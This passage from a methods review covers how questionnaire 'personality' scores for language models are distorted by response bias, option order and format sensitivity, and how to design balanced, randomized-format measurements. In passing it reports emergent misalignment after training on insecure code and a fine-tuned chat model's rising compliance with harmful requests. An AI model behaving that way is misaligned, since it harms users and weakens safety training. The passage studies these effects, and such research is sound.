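The pattern's persistence with reversed options doesn't show whether the bias depends on the format. Suppose one model has a bias of +0.5 toward agreement and another has a bias of −0.5, and both biases come from a preference for high or low numbers. Reversing the scale changes the first model's bias to −0.5 and the second's to +0.5. The variance of the bias stays the same, and so does the link between consistency and reverse keying. Both would also stay the same if neither model's bias had changed, so the pattern would persist under either extreme format sensitivity or none.

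Calculating $\hat b$ for each model in both option orders makes the two cases easy to tell apart. If $\hat b$ keeps its sign, this indicates a tendency to agree or disagree with the words, and if it switches sign, a preference for a number or a place in the list. A model can have both. If $\hat b$ is +0.7 in one order and +0.1 in the other, the stable part is their mean, +0.4, and the part that depends on order is ±0.3.

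Averaging over both orders would leave this model with a bias of +0.4.

Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the response scale for half the items of a questionnaire, a design they describe as untested. It should counter a preference for particular numbers or positions, because that bias would raise the scores on half the items and lower them on the other half. It would not correct for a model that agrees with every statement wherever "agree" appears on the scale.

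### Another explanation: claims of inner experience

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret how scores vary together across their 50 models differently, linking it to claims of inner experience and to social desirability. Their main component explained 47.1% of the variance, compared with 12.0% and 6.8% for the next two. Its correlation with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores was above 0.5 in absolute value.

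The scoring method leaves room for response bias. For each questionnaire, it extracts a leading pattern from the models' own answers and scores the models on that pattern instead of using the usual scoring key. If models differ mostly in how much they agree with questionnaire items, this pattern can reflect that tendency, and the component shared by all 45 questionnaires would then be a general response bias.

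However, the human ratings of the items are evidence against a bias unrelated to content. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. With the other ratings held constant, an item's correlation with the component rose by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in inner-life content, and fell by 0.41 for each standard deviation increase in social desirability.

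The team also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The variance between models fell by about 61%, which fits the idea that models differ in whether they claim experiences for themselves. It also fits a simpler explanation, that models can roughly predict what a typical person would answer. The items on which variance fell most include hearing an inner voice while reading, but also working persistently until a task is finished, which a model could endorse without claiming any feelings.

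Among individual items, a statement about seldom changing one's mind has the highest correlation with the component (+0.83), and "How I dress is important to me" has the lowest (−0.82). Seven of the ten lowest come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to punishment and reward. The published scales run from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", so a low number means agreement. If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that numbering, models high on the component were agreeing with these statements too. The component would then reflect agreement with the statements more than a preference for high numbers.

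### Whether the two accounts conflict

They conflict less than they seem to, because the forward and reverse test can classify a tendency to claim or deny inner experience as response bias. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are opposites on neuroticism, but both describe having or controlling a feeling. A model trained to deny having feelings might answer 2 to both, which the formulas score as a neutral trait of 3 and a bias of −1. A model that readily claims feelings might answer 4 to both, which gives the same trait score and a bias of +1. Both models are responding to content the items share, so the test shows only that their answers don't follow the keying, not that they ignore the content.

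This would also explain why the 56 models show biases in both directions and trait estimates that cluster near the midpoint.

The results on social desirability are harder to reconcile. A model that presents itself favorably agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things". The test counts that as trait variation, which made up only 10–19% of the differences between models. Yet in Plisiecki and colleagues' analysis, desirability was the strongest of the six properties. The choice of models may explain part of this discrepancy, since their 50 models include many large proprietary systems, while most of the 56 are open models and some are very small. The six ratings also left most of the variation between items unexplained.

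Three checks would help separate the possible causes of a measured bias.

| Check | Preference for a place or number | Tendency to agree with any statement | Claiming or denying inner experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the option order | Bias changes sign | Bias stays the same | Bias stays the same |
| Use only items about observable behavior | Bias stays the same | Bias stays the same | Bias shrinks |
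| Use choices between gambles, with no statements | Bias stays the same | Bias disappears | Bias disappears |

Some evidence for the last check already exists. The link between consistency and reverse keying also held for the choice tasks, which don't ask models to agree with statements or report feelings. At least part of the bias must therefore come from something else, and the obvious candidate is a preference for a particular option letter or position. However, one of these tasks had a confound, because the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses.

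The second check needs pairs of opposite items about behavior, such as arriving early and arriving late, alongside pairs about feelings. The same models should answer both sets with the response options in both orders.

Plisiecki and colleagues also have data for a quick test. One of their 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, measures nothing because its eight statements depend on a meaningless word. A strong correlation between Gavagai scores and the main component would favor a general response bias, while a weak one would favor an explanation based on content.

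### Model differences that go beyond a general bias

Models can differ in real ways even when response bias is large. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences without reverse-keyed items. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, moral or masculine each word is, and repeated every rating five times. A model that tends to give high ratings does so for all words, so its overall average captures its bias. The remaining variation, apart from noise, reflects how the model rates particular words.

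These word-specific differences made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. They were also systematic, since a model's deviations on 13 of the properties predicted its deviations on the remaining one better than other models' deviations did. Some of this may reflect how models use the scale rather than how they judge the words. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others will rate strongly positive and strongly negative words differently from them, and the analysis would count that difference as word-specific.

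Statements written for language models may also attract less bias than those borrowed from human questionnaires. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 statements about chatbot habits, such as giving more background than the user asked for, and reverse-keyed about half of them. On the five scales formed from 100 of these items, the gap between forward- and reverse-keyed items was at most 0.22. This suggests little bias, but two of the scales kept few reverse-keyed items. If the gap is an average over all 25 models, opposite biases in different models could also have cancelled out.

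A scale can pass the forward and reverse test and still measure only how a model describes itself. The scales Contreras tested had high internal consistency and gave nearly identical results when repeated, but they hardly predicted behavior. Models' scores had an average correlation of 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of how the models responded to users. Only wordiness had a noticeably higher correlation, at 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain.

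### Whether post-training causes the bias

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Sühr and colleagues suggested that it might cause agreement bias, because the people who rate answers during training may prefer models that agree with them. Meyer and colleagues doubt this, because training that rewards agreement should push all models the same way and they found biases in both directions. Training that rewards a favorable self-image should produce variation in traits, but they found little.

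Meyer and colleagues' argument counts against the idea that all post-training has one common effect, but it is weaker against the idea that developers train their models differently. One developer may teach a model to deny having feelings while another encourages a warm and human manner, and the biases would then point in opposite directions. They acknowledge that the study has no base models for comparison, since all 56 models had been through post-training.

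Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively attribute their component to post-training that makes models agreeable but discourages them from presenting themselves as human. They note that this does not easily explain why models from the same company can score far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while the top of the range was 8.05.

Zierahn and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that instruction tuning shifted Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits. Across their 244 models, scores on four of the five scales correlated with one another at 0.92 or more. A general shift toward desirable answers could produce such correlations, and so could a response bias if the scales have unequal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Averaging the forward- and reverse-keyed items separately for each base model and its tuned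 version would show how much of the shift comes from desirable answering and how much from response bias.

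## Checking whether fine-tuning changed the sensitivity

Format sensitivity can make trait scores correlate across fine-tuned variants only if some variants are more sensitive than others. A researcher can check this before interpreting any trait score by giving the starting model and every variant the same items in the same set of formats, then comparing how much each model's answers change between formats.

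### A before-and-after test

The researcher chooses a set of formats, say twelve, in which each option order appears as often as its reverse. Every model answers every item in all twelve formats, several times if the readout samples answers. The researcher then averages each model's answers within each format, without reverse-scoring the reverse-keyed items, because on a balanced scale reverse-scoring would cancel a format's push toward agreement. A model's traits add the same amount to this average in every format, so differences between the twelve averages come from the formats and from random noise. The standard deviation of the twelve averages is the model's spread across formats.

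Ignoring noise, this spread in the score equation is the sensitivity $s(v)$ times a number that depends only on the formats. If the starting model has a spread of 0.40 and a variant has a spread of 0.20, the variant is half as sensitive. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in these averages, as they do in a trait score. The researcher can also compute the spread for each item and average those spreads to see how unstable individual answers are.

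Random noise inflates the observed spread. If each format average rests on $n$ runs, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{format averages}) = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the spread that the formats cause and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation between runs in the same format. Suppose that for one item $\sigma_F$ is 0.20 both before and after fine-tuning, while $\sigma_E$ falls from 0.60 to 0.30. With three runs per format, the observed spread falls from 0.40 to 0.26. This looks like a one-third drop in format sensitivity, but only the noise has changed. Subtracting $\sigma_E^2/n$ from each model's variance before comparing them removes the error.

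Finally, the researcher can bootstrap an interval for the change. They draw as many items as the questionnaire contains, at random and with replacement, then recompute both models' spreads from those items and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The researcher has to use the same draw for both models, because an item that is highly sensitive to format in one model is probably highly sensitive in the other too.

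This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Redrawing the formats as well shows whether the result would hold for other formats. Training a variant again with a different random seed shows how much of the change came from randomness in training.

### A full test on search results

Choi ran almost exactly this test on search relevance instead of questionnaires. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query, and Choi scored them with nDCG@10, which rates the order of the ten top-ranked passages from 0 to 1. Each model did the task under the same ten paraphrased instructions before and after fine-tuning, and Choi calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores each time.

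Fine-tuning used the same 10,000 query–passage pairs each time, with either a short instruction or one that gave a detailed, strict definition of relevance. Neither instruction was among the ten used for testing. The figures after training are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Before | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
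| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (71% lower) | 0.0299 (67% lower) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (57% lower) | 0.0152 (54% lower) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (31% lower) | 0.0189 (50% higher) |

For the two smaller models, all four intervals lie below zero, so the reductions are reliable. Neither change is reliable for the 8-billion-parameter model, because both intervals include zero. They run from −0.0151 to +0.0032 for the short instruction and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 for the detailed one.

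The two 8-billion variants were trained on identical examples, however, and the wording of one instruction made their sensitivities differ reliably, by 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. The difference had the same sign with all three seeds, and a third training instruction gave almost the same contrast with the short one. Comparing the variants directly removes the uncertain starting value against which both changes are measured. This comparison is also the important one for co-movement, since a change that all variants share adds nothing to the correlations between their scores.

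This result did not clearly replicate in other models of similar size. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with an interval that includes zero, and Mistral-7B showed no difference.

The large reductions in the small models may not carry over to questionnaires. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.20 under its worst instruction and 0.48 under its best. Training with the short instruction raised the worst case to 0.48, so much of the drop in spread came from the model learning to do the task under instructions it had handled badly. A personality item has no correct answer, so training can't pull all the formats toward one. All of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't describe what happens when a developer first turns a base model into a chatbot.

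Choi also compared two readouts on a second task, judging whether products match a shopping query. When Qwen3-8B wrote its answer, the spread rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi took the more probable of the two labels, the spread went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Training seemed to make the model more sensitive under the first readout but changed little under the second. Unreadable answers can't explain this, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid. But Choi gives no intervals for these figures, and the differences are a few thousandths, so there may have been no real change under either readout. Because the apparent effect of training still depended on the readout, a sensitivity check needs a second one, just as a trait comparison does.

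### Less variable questionnaire answers after instruction tuning

Questionnaires also provide evidence, though it is harder to interpret. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Meyer and colleagues did not have this comparison when they doubted that post-training causes response bias. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and goal-directed behavior.

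The tuned models' scores varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. A figure caption in the same paper gives a 60–66% drop in median absolute deviation. The drop was statistically significant for every trait except agreeableness.

Han and colleagues also used the Big Five scores to predict self-regulation. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to it. In the tuned models, all five traits were, and those two links were stronger. The coefficient rose from 7.6 to 12.3 for conscientiousness and from 6.6 to 11.4 for agreeableness. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning gives models a more consolidated personality.

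Lower noise alone could produce stronger links. Random error blurs both scores and pulls their correlation toward zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

Here $\text{rel}$ is the reliability of a score, the share of its variance that is not random noise. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.20. If both reliabilities are 0.8 instead, the observed correlation doubles to 0.40, although the true correlation is the same.

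The reported drops in variability are large enough to produce an effect of this kind. Suppose the base models' reliability was 0.4 and the variability that dropped was all noise. A 40% cut in its standard deviation would raise the reliability to 0.65 and the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.32. A 60% cut would raise the correlation to 0.40. In a regression with a single predictor, raising the reliability from 0.4 to 0.65 multiplies the slope by 1.6, which is about how much the coefficients for conscientiousness and agreeableness grew.

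Noise is a less convincing explanation for neuroticism, whose coefficient went from undetectable to −16.3. That link could arise if tuned models differ in how favorably they present themselves, since a favorable answer means low neuroticism and high self-regulation. The evidence for all these links is weaker than it looks, because each group contains only six models and the regressions appear to treat each model's 27 sets of answers as separate data points.

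The drop in variability also doesn't show that format sensitivity fell, because the whole drop could come from steadier sampling. The 27 sets come from three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its words, so a base model at a high temperature can give very different answers to the same prompt. Separating the variation between prompts from the variation between runs, as in the variance formula above, would settle the question. Mixing the prompts also affects the correlations between traits, because a system prompt that shifts the answers to both questionnaires makes their scores move together.

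### Correcting correlations for noise

A researcher who finds higher correlations after fine-tuning can correct for noise by dividing each observed correlation by $\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$, where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two trait scores. To estimate each reliability, the researcher gives every variant the questionnaire twice and correlates the two sets of scores across variants. If the corrected correlations are the same before and after fine-tuning, noise is enough to explain the rise.

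The correction does not separate the effect of a trait from that of a method factor. When both runs use the same format, its effect is present in both and counts as reliable variance. In the earlier example, two unrelated traits correlated at 0.64 because the variants differed in format sensitivity. With a reliability of 0.5, noise would halve the observed correlation to 0.32. The correction would bring it back to 0.64, which is still entirely spurious.

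Fine-tuning can therefore raise correlations by reducing noise, and lower them by making the variants more alike in their sensitivity, which shrinks the spurious part. If both happen, a correlation may hardly change.

### Smaller differences between assigned personalities

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, report that fine-tuning cut the spread of questionnaire answers by roughly 15–33%, which seems to show that it changed the models' sensitivity to format. They trained models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had been labeled high or low on each Big Five trait. The models then answered a Big Five questionnaire in three formats, with numbers, words or letters as response options.

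Rajput and colleagues told each model to answer as 32 different personalities, one for every combination of high and low on the five traits. The spread they report is how much the answers varied across these personalities within each format, not between formats. A smaller spread can mean steadier answers, but it can also mean that the model is less influenced by the assigned personality, which would be a loss of signal. The second reading has some support, since no model reproduced more than three of the 32 profiles correctly.

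The same figures allow a rough comparison of the formats. Before training, GPT-3.5's spread was 1.80 with numbers, 1.52 with words and 1.81 with letters, a gap of 0.29 between the highest and lowest. After training on the essays, the gap was 0.07. In Llama-3.2-3B, it shrank from 0.23 to 0.04. The results for the two Gemma models were less consistent. Training on essays alone widened the gap in Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.18, and adding questionnaire items to the training widened it in Gemma-7B from 0.14 to 0.23.

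Rajput and colleagues conclude that format hardly matters after fine-tuning. But all three of their formats list the agreeing option first, so the test could not have detected a preference for early or late options. They also excluded the 6–10% of answers that did not follow the requested form, and format may have mattered most in those answers.

### More extreme answers after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also make answers less stable and more extreme. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. To test how such training affects questionnaire answers, Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on computer code with security flaws and, as a control, trained copies of the same models on secure code. Each model then answered each item ten times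 as each of 100 characters.

They measured *susceptibility* and *robustness*. To calculate susceptibility, they averaged a model's ten answers to each item for each character, took the standard deviation of those averages across the 100 characters, and averaged the result over all items. Susceptibility is high when the characters answer differently from one another. To calculate robustness, they took the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers for each character and item, averaged it over all such pairs, and divided 1 by the result. Robustness is high when a character's repeated answers to an item vary little.

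The Big Five Inventory results are for GPT-4o only:

| | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at an end point (1 or 5) | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Change in susceptibility | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in robustness | – | −57% | −77% |

The doubling of end-point answers matches the third route to co-movement, in which a variant spreads its scores away from the midpoint. This stretching would also explain much of the higher susceptibility, because moving all answers outward pulls the characters' averages apart. If it explained the entire 88% increase, a trait score of 3.4 would become 3.75 with no change in the trait. The model had not simply lost the ability to use a rating scale. When Costa and Vicente gave it a table that assigned numbers to letters and asked for one letter's number, it was right all 300 times.

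The control training, which used harmless code, left the share of extreme Big Five answers almost unchanged but more than doubled the typical variation between repeated answers. On a moral questionnaire, it raised the share of extreme answers from 19% to 48%. So harmless training can change how a model uses a rating scale, and for researchers comparing ordinary variants, measuring this change on one questionnaire is not enough to predict it on another.

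Costa and Vicente varied the characters but not the formats, so the change could be a response bias that is the same in every format. When given no character to play, most variants trained on insecure code scored high on all five moral scales. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a breakdown of the model's usual assistant character, but a tendency to choose high numbers would also raise all five scores, because each is a plain average of ratings from 0 to 5. Repeating the test with 0 as the strongest agreement would help separate the two explanations.

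### Cases in which tuning did not reduce sensitivity

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested whether instruction tuning makes option labels matter less. It compared five instruction-tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, using letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals as option labels. Each pair was compared both with and without three solved examples in the prompt. Tuning narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst labels in only five of the ten comparisons, although it raised average accuracy in nine.

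Accuracy and sensitivity can rise together, as they did in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without examples, tuning raised its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with ordinary numbers and by almost nothing with the other labels, so the gap between labels grew. In the 14-billion model, tuning helped most with Roman numerals, where accuracy had been weakest, and the gap shrank by 26 points. Choi found the reverse, with training helping the small models most.

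Some of the gap comes from strict scoring. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it matched the requested label exactly, and many models wrote an ordinary number when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. A questionnaire parser that accepted either form would remove part of the problem.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tuned five base models on three data sets and measured how sensitive the models were to spelling errors, rewordings and format changes that keep a prompt's intent. Conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base versions, and Llama-3-8B became more sensitive whichever data set it was tuned on.

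Their experiment also points to a cause. In conventional tuning, the model learns only from the responses, not the prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight given to each and found that less weight on the responses consistently lowered the sensitivity. They suspect that full weight makes a model memorize common response patterns. Two developers could therefore tune the same base model on the same data and get different sensitivities because of one setting, which neither would think to mention when reporting personality scores.

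### Order effects in ten variants of one model

The studies above compare a model with one or a few tuned versions. For co-movement, it is more useful to know how much the sensitivity differs across many variants of one starting model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating this. The study used ten variants of Phi-3-mini, a small chat model. Earlier researchers had trained these variants on Reddit posts by different groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The variants answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each, with the response scale reversed for half of the answers.

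Reversing the scale shifted every variant's average answer toward the options that came later in the list. The averages for the two orders differed by 0.13 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Williams and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting model rather than the fine-tuning, because it also appeared when the original Phi-3-mini answered in the role of each group.

That explains the direction of the effect better than its size. When the original model played the ten groups, the difference between orders ranged from 0.17 to 0.23. Across the ten trained variants, it ranged from 0.13 for conservatives to 0.30 for old people, a spread almost three times as wide. The variants seem to have inherited a preference for later options, which training weakened in some and strengthened in others. The score equation assumes this pattern.

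The published figures give a rough estimate of the spread in $s$. Across the ten variants, the two orders differ by about 0.5 to 1.2 steps on a five-point scale. Half of each difference is the push in a single order, and these pushes have a standard deviation of 0.14 steps. The earlier rough check based on 13 open models also had a standard deviation of 0.14, which gave a correlation of 0.18 between two unrelated forward-only traits.

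A correlation of 0.18 is too small to explain strong co-movement, but option order is only one part of a format, and labels and instructions could add to the spread. The starting model is also small, and the training used social media posts, so variants of a larger model trained for other purposes could differ either more or less.

### The chat template used in training

How much a variant appears to have changed can also depend on whether the test prompt resembles its training prompts. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an older study about safety, gives the clearest demonstration. It trained Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics and then tested it with 400 harmful requests, varying the prompt template in both training and testing.

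One version was trained with a minimal chat template. When it was tested with that template, its compliance with the harmful requests rose from 2.75% before training to 11.0% after. With a template that adds a general sentence about following instructions, compliance rose from 4.75% to 20.5%. With one that adds a safety reminder, it rose from zero to 1.1%. The safety reminder changes the meaning of the prompt, so that template is not an equivalent format. The other two are closer to equivalent, yet the same training appears to have raised compliance by about twice as many percentage points with the instruction-following template as with the minimal one.

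Lyu and colleagues also found that the model was often less safe when the training and test templates matched. Similarly, if one developer trained a variant with the system prompt that a researcher later uses for a questionnaire and another developer did not, the first variant may appear to have changed more. Researchers who train their own variants can use the same training template for all of them. Those who compare other people's variants can look up the system prompt used in training and ask a subset of items both with and without it.

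### The missing experiment

None of these studies relates the variants' format sensitivity to the correlations between their trait scores. Williams and colleagues come closest. They measured order effects in ten variants of one model and separately calculated how answers to different survey questions correlate across those variants. Averaging over both option orders before calculating the correlations was good practice for their purpose, but it removed the order effects.

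A direct test needs many variants of one starting model, trained so that traits and sensitivity vary independently. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the traits by building training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the answers, in steps of 10 percentage points, matched the majority opinion of one social group and the rest matched an opposing group. These 11 mixtures, five sequences of training methods and three pairs of groups give 165 combinations for each starting model. The models' opinions followed the mixture, so an experimenter can roughly predict each variant's opinions. To vary the sensitivity, the experimenter could use different training instructions, as Choi did, or different weights on prompts and responses, as Chatterjee and colleagues did.

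Each variant would then answer several trait scales in both option orders, with different labels and instructions. Some scales should have only forward-keyed items, and others an equal number of forward- and reverse-keyed items. The experimenter should estimate each variant's sensitivity from a separate set of items, so that a chance error in one answer can't affect both the sensitivity estimate and the trait score.

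The two explanations for co-movement make different predictions:

| Test | If format sensitivity causes it | If a real change in traits causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relate forward-only scores to sensitivity in one option order, then in the reverse order | The relationship changes sign | No consistent relationship |
| Hold sensitivity constant statistically | The correlations between traits shrink | The correlations stay |
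| Compare variants with the same opinion training but different sensitivity | Their scores still move together | Their scores hardly differ |
| Use balanced scales | The correlations largely disappear | The correlations stay |

These predictions apply to a push toward one end of the scale. Balanced scales would not remove a pull toward the midpoint or a greater use of the end points, so the experimenter should also record how far each answer is from the midpoint. Both explanations may be partly right, and then the correlations would shrink but not disappear.

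An observed correlation of 0.18 across ten variants is almost uninformative, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.51 to +0.73. Excluding zero at that correlation would take roughly 120 variants. Liu and colleagues trained more than that for each starting model, and Chatterjee and colleagues trained 105. A test that reverses the option order needs fewer variants because it compares each variant with itself. A first attempt could use the ten existing Reddit variants, without new training. Their answers in each order would show whether the variants with the largest order effects also have the most unusual scores on unrelated questions.

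## Designing and running a randomized-format average

Researchers can reduce the effect of format sensitivity on trait scores without knowing which variants are the most sensitive. In randomized-format averaging, they ask each item in several equivalent formats and average the answers. Format effects in opposite directions cancel, and the remaining effect shrinks as the number of formats grows. However, a careless design can leave enough of a shared format effect to make unrelated traits correlate.

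### Deciding which formats are equivalent

The researcher first writes down what must stay the same in every format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires equivalent prompts to share the task or scoring rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. For a questionnaire, this means the same items, the same number of options with the same meanings, the same role, the same readout and the same reasoning setting. Labels are a borderline case because "B" and "2" are slightly different answer formats but refer to the same option. Order, labels, instruction, wording and separators can vary, while each model keeps its own chat template.

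Paraphrases need the most checking, because one that adds a criterion is a different instrument, while near-identical ones would hide the sensitivity. In *How many prompts, models, and runs*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, Kishore (2026) recommends that two experts confirm the versions are equivalent before data collection. The versions that Schwager and colleagues assembled for the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad are a convenient starting pool for instructions, wordings and labels, but the researcher has to add the reversed option orders.

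A short pilot will catch formats that don't work. When Messing gave three models exam questions from MMLU, their accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% under four versions of the prompt, and differences between versions made up only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth version lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Had Messing counted those replies as wrong, differences between versions would have made up 70% of the variance. One broken format can look like extreme format sensitivity. A researcher who finds one should remove it for every variant, including those that gave enough valid answers with it, and should set the minimum rate of valid answers before looking at any scores.

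### Building the set

Option order is important enough to balance deliberately rather than randomize. For example, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used two prompts for each questionnaire, identical except that one listed the options from high to low and the other from low to high. Two formats that differ only in this way are called a counterbalanced pair.

Its prompts have no option labels, because the model replies with a phrase such as "Somewhat like me". If a prompt does have labels, they should stay in place when the researcher reverses the options. The letter A then stands for "very inaccurate" in one order and "very accurate" in the other, so a preference for the letter A or for the first place has opposite effects on the score in the two orders. If the labels moved with the options, "E. Very accurate" would go to the top of the list, and a preference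 for the letter E would raise the score in both orders.

Instructions, wordings and separators have no natural opposite, so the researcher draws them at random. A set of eight formats could consist of these four pairs, each with the lowest option first and then with the highest option first:

| Pair | Labels | Instruction | Item wording | Separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to E | Version 3 | Original | Brackets, one option per line |
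| 2 | A to E | Version 1 | Paraphrase 4 | Full stops, one option per line |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Version 5 | Paraphrase 2 | Brackets, all on one line |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | Version 2 | Paraphrase 1 | Full stops, one option per line |

The researcher should draw the list with a random number generator, record the seed, and save the list before testing any variant. The researcher then tests every variant on the same list. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated ratings, the average rating ranges from 2.47 under one wording of the instructions to 3.04 under another. Two equally good sets of answers would appear 0.57 points apart if one were rated under each wording. Comparing variants on the same list cancels any shift that affects them all equally.

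### From replies to a trait score

The researcher has to convert every reply to the same scale before averaging. On a five-point scale with the lowest option first, the value is the position of the chosen option, from 1 to 5. With the highest option first, it is 6 minus that position. For reverse-keyed items, the researcher also subtracts this value from 6 when computing the trait score. If a model replies "B" to "Keep in the background" and "very accurate" is option A, it has chosen "moderately accurate", which is 4. The item is reverse-keyed for extraversion, so it counts as 2. It is easy to forget one of the two subtractions, but running a few invented replies through the scoring program will reveal the mistake.

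The researcher then computes one trait score per format and averages the scores. Pooling all the answers instead would give less weight to a format in which a variant refused more often, and this could upset the balance between the two orders.

In the following invented example, two variants answer a scale with only forward-keyed items in the eight formats above.

| Pair | Variant A, lowest first | Variant A, highest first | Variant B, lowest first | Variant B, highest first | B minus A, averaged over the pair |
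|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.15 |

Variant A averages 3.6 and variant B averages 3.8, a difference of 0.20. The difference would have been 0.45 using only the lowest-first formats and −0.05 using only the highest-first formats.

The standard deviation of the eight scores is 0.39 for variant A and 0.13 for variant B. These figures belong beside the means because they show that A depends much more on the format. The uncertainty of the difference comes from the last column, not from these standard deviations. The four pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, so their mean has a standard error of 0.046 and a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.35. With only four values, the interval relies heavily on the assumption that such differences are normally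 distributed.

### How many formats to use

Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, divides the variation in scores among its sources and predicts how reliable other designs would be. For the average of $K$ randomly drawn formats with $R$ repeats of each, the reliability of a trait score is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V}{V + \dfrac{F}{K} + \dfrac{E}{KR}}$$

$V$ is the variance of true trait scores between variants. $F$ is the variant-by-format variance, which measures how differently the variants react to the same change of format. $E$ is the noise variance between repeats in one format. This reliability counts format effects as error too, unlike the reliability in the earlier correction for noise.

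Suppose $V$ is 0.04, $F$ is 0.08 and $E$ is 0.04.

| Formats | Repeats of each | Calls per item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.80 |

Repeating one format cannot raise the reliability above 0.33 here, because repeats reduce only $E$. Always taking the most probable answer, or reading option probabilities, has the same limit.

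Solving the formula for $K$ gives the number of formats needed for a target reliability $\rho$:

$$K = \frac{F + E/R}{V} \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With the values above and one repeat, a target of 0.8 needs 3 × 4 = 12 formats, and a target of 0.9 needs 3 × 9 = 27. Variants that differ more need fewer formats. If $V$ were 0.16 instead of 0.04, three would be enough for a target of 0.8.

Kishore's simulated example follows the same pattern. Three models rate 120 learner responses under four wordings, five times each. Repeated ratings by one model under one wording agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 when the choice of wording and model counts as error. Averaging five repeats raises it to 0.78, and averaging one rating under each of the four wordings raises it to 0.84.

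To estimate the three variances, the researcher can run a pilot with several variants, formats and repeats and fit a mixed model to the trait scores. Adapted from Kishore's code for the statistical program R, the command is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|variant) + (1|format) + (1|variant:format), data = pilot)
```

The `variant` term estimates $V$, the `variant:format` term estimates $F$, and the residual estimates $E$. The `format` term captures shifts common to all variants, which matter only when the researcher compares scores with those from another study that used different formats.

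The pilot needs at least two repeats per format if answers vary between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, used three because noise cannot be separated from the highest-order interaction with only one. It also points out that adding questions does not reduce disagreement between judges over which system is better. Similarly, adding items to a scale does not reduce a format effect that shifts all of them.

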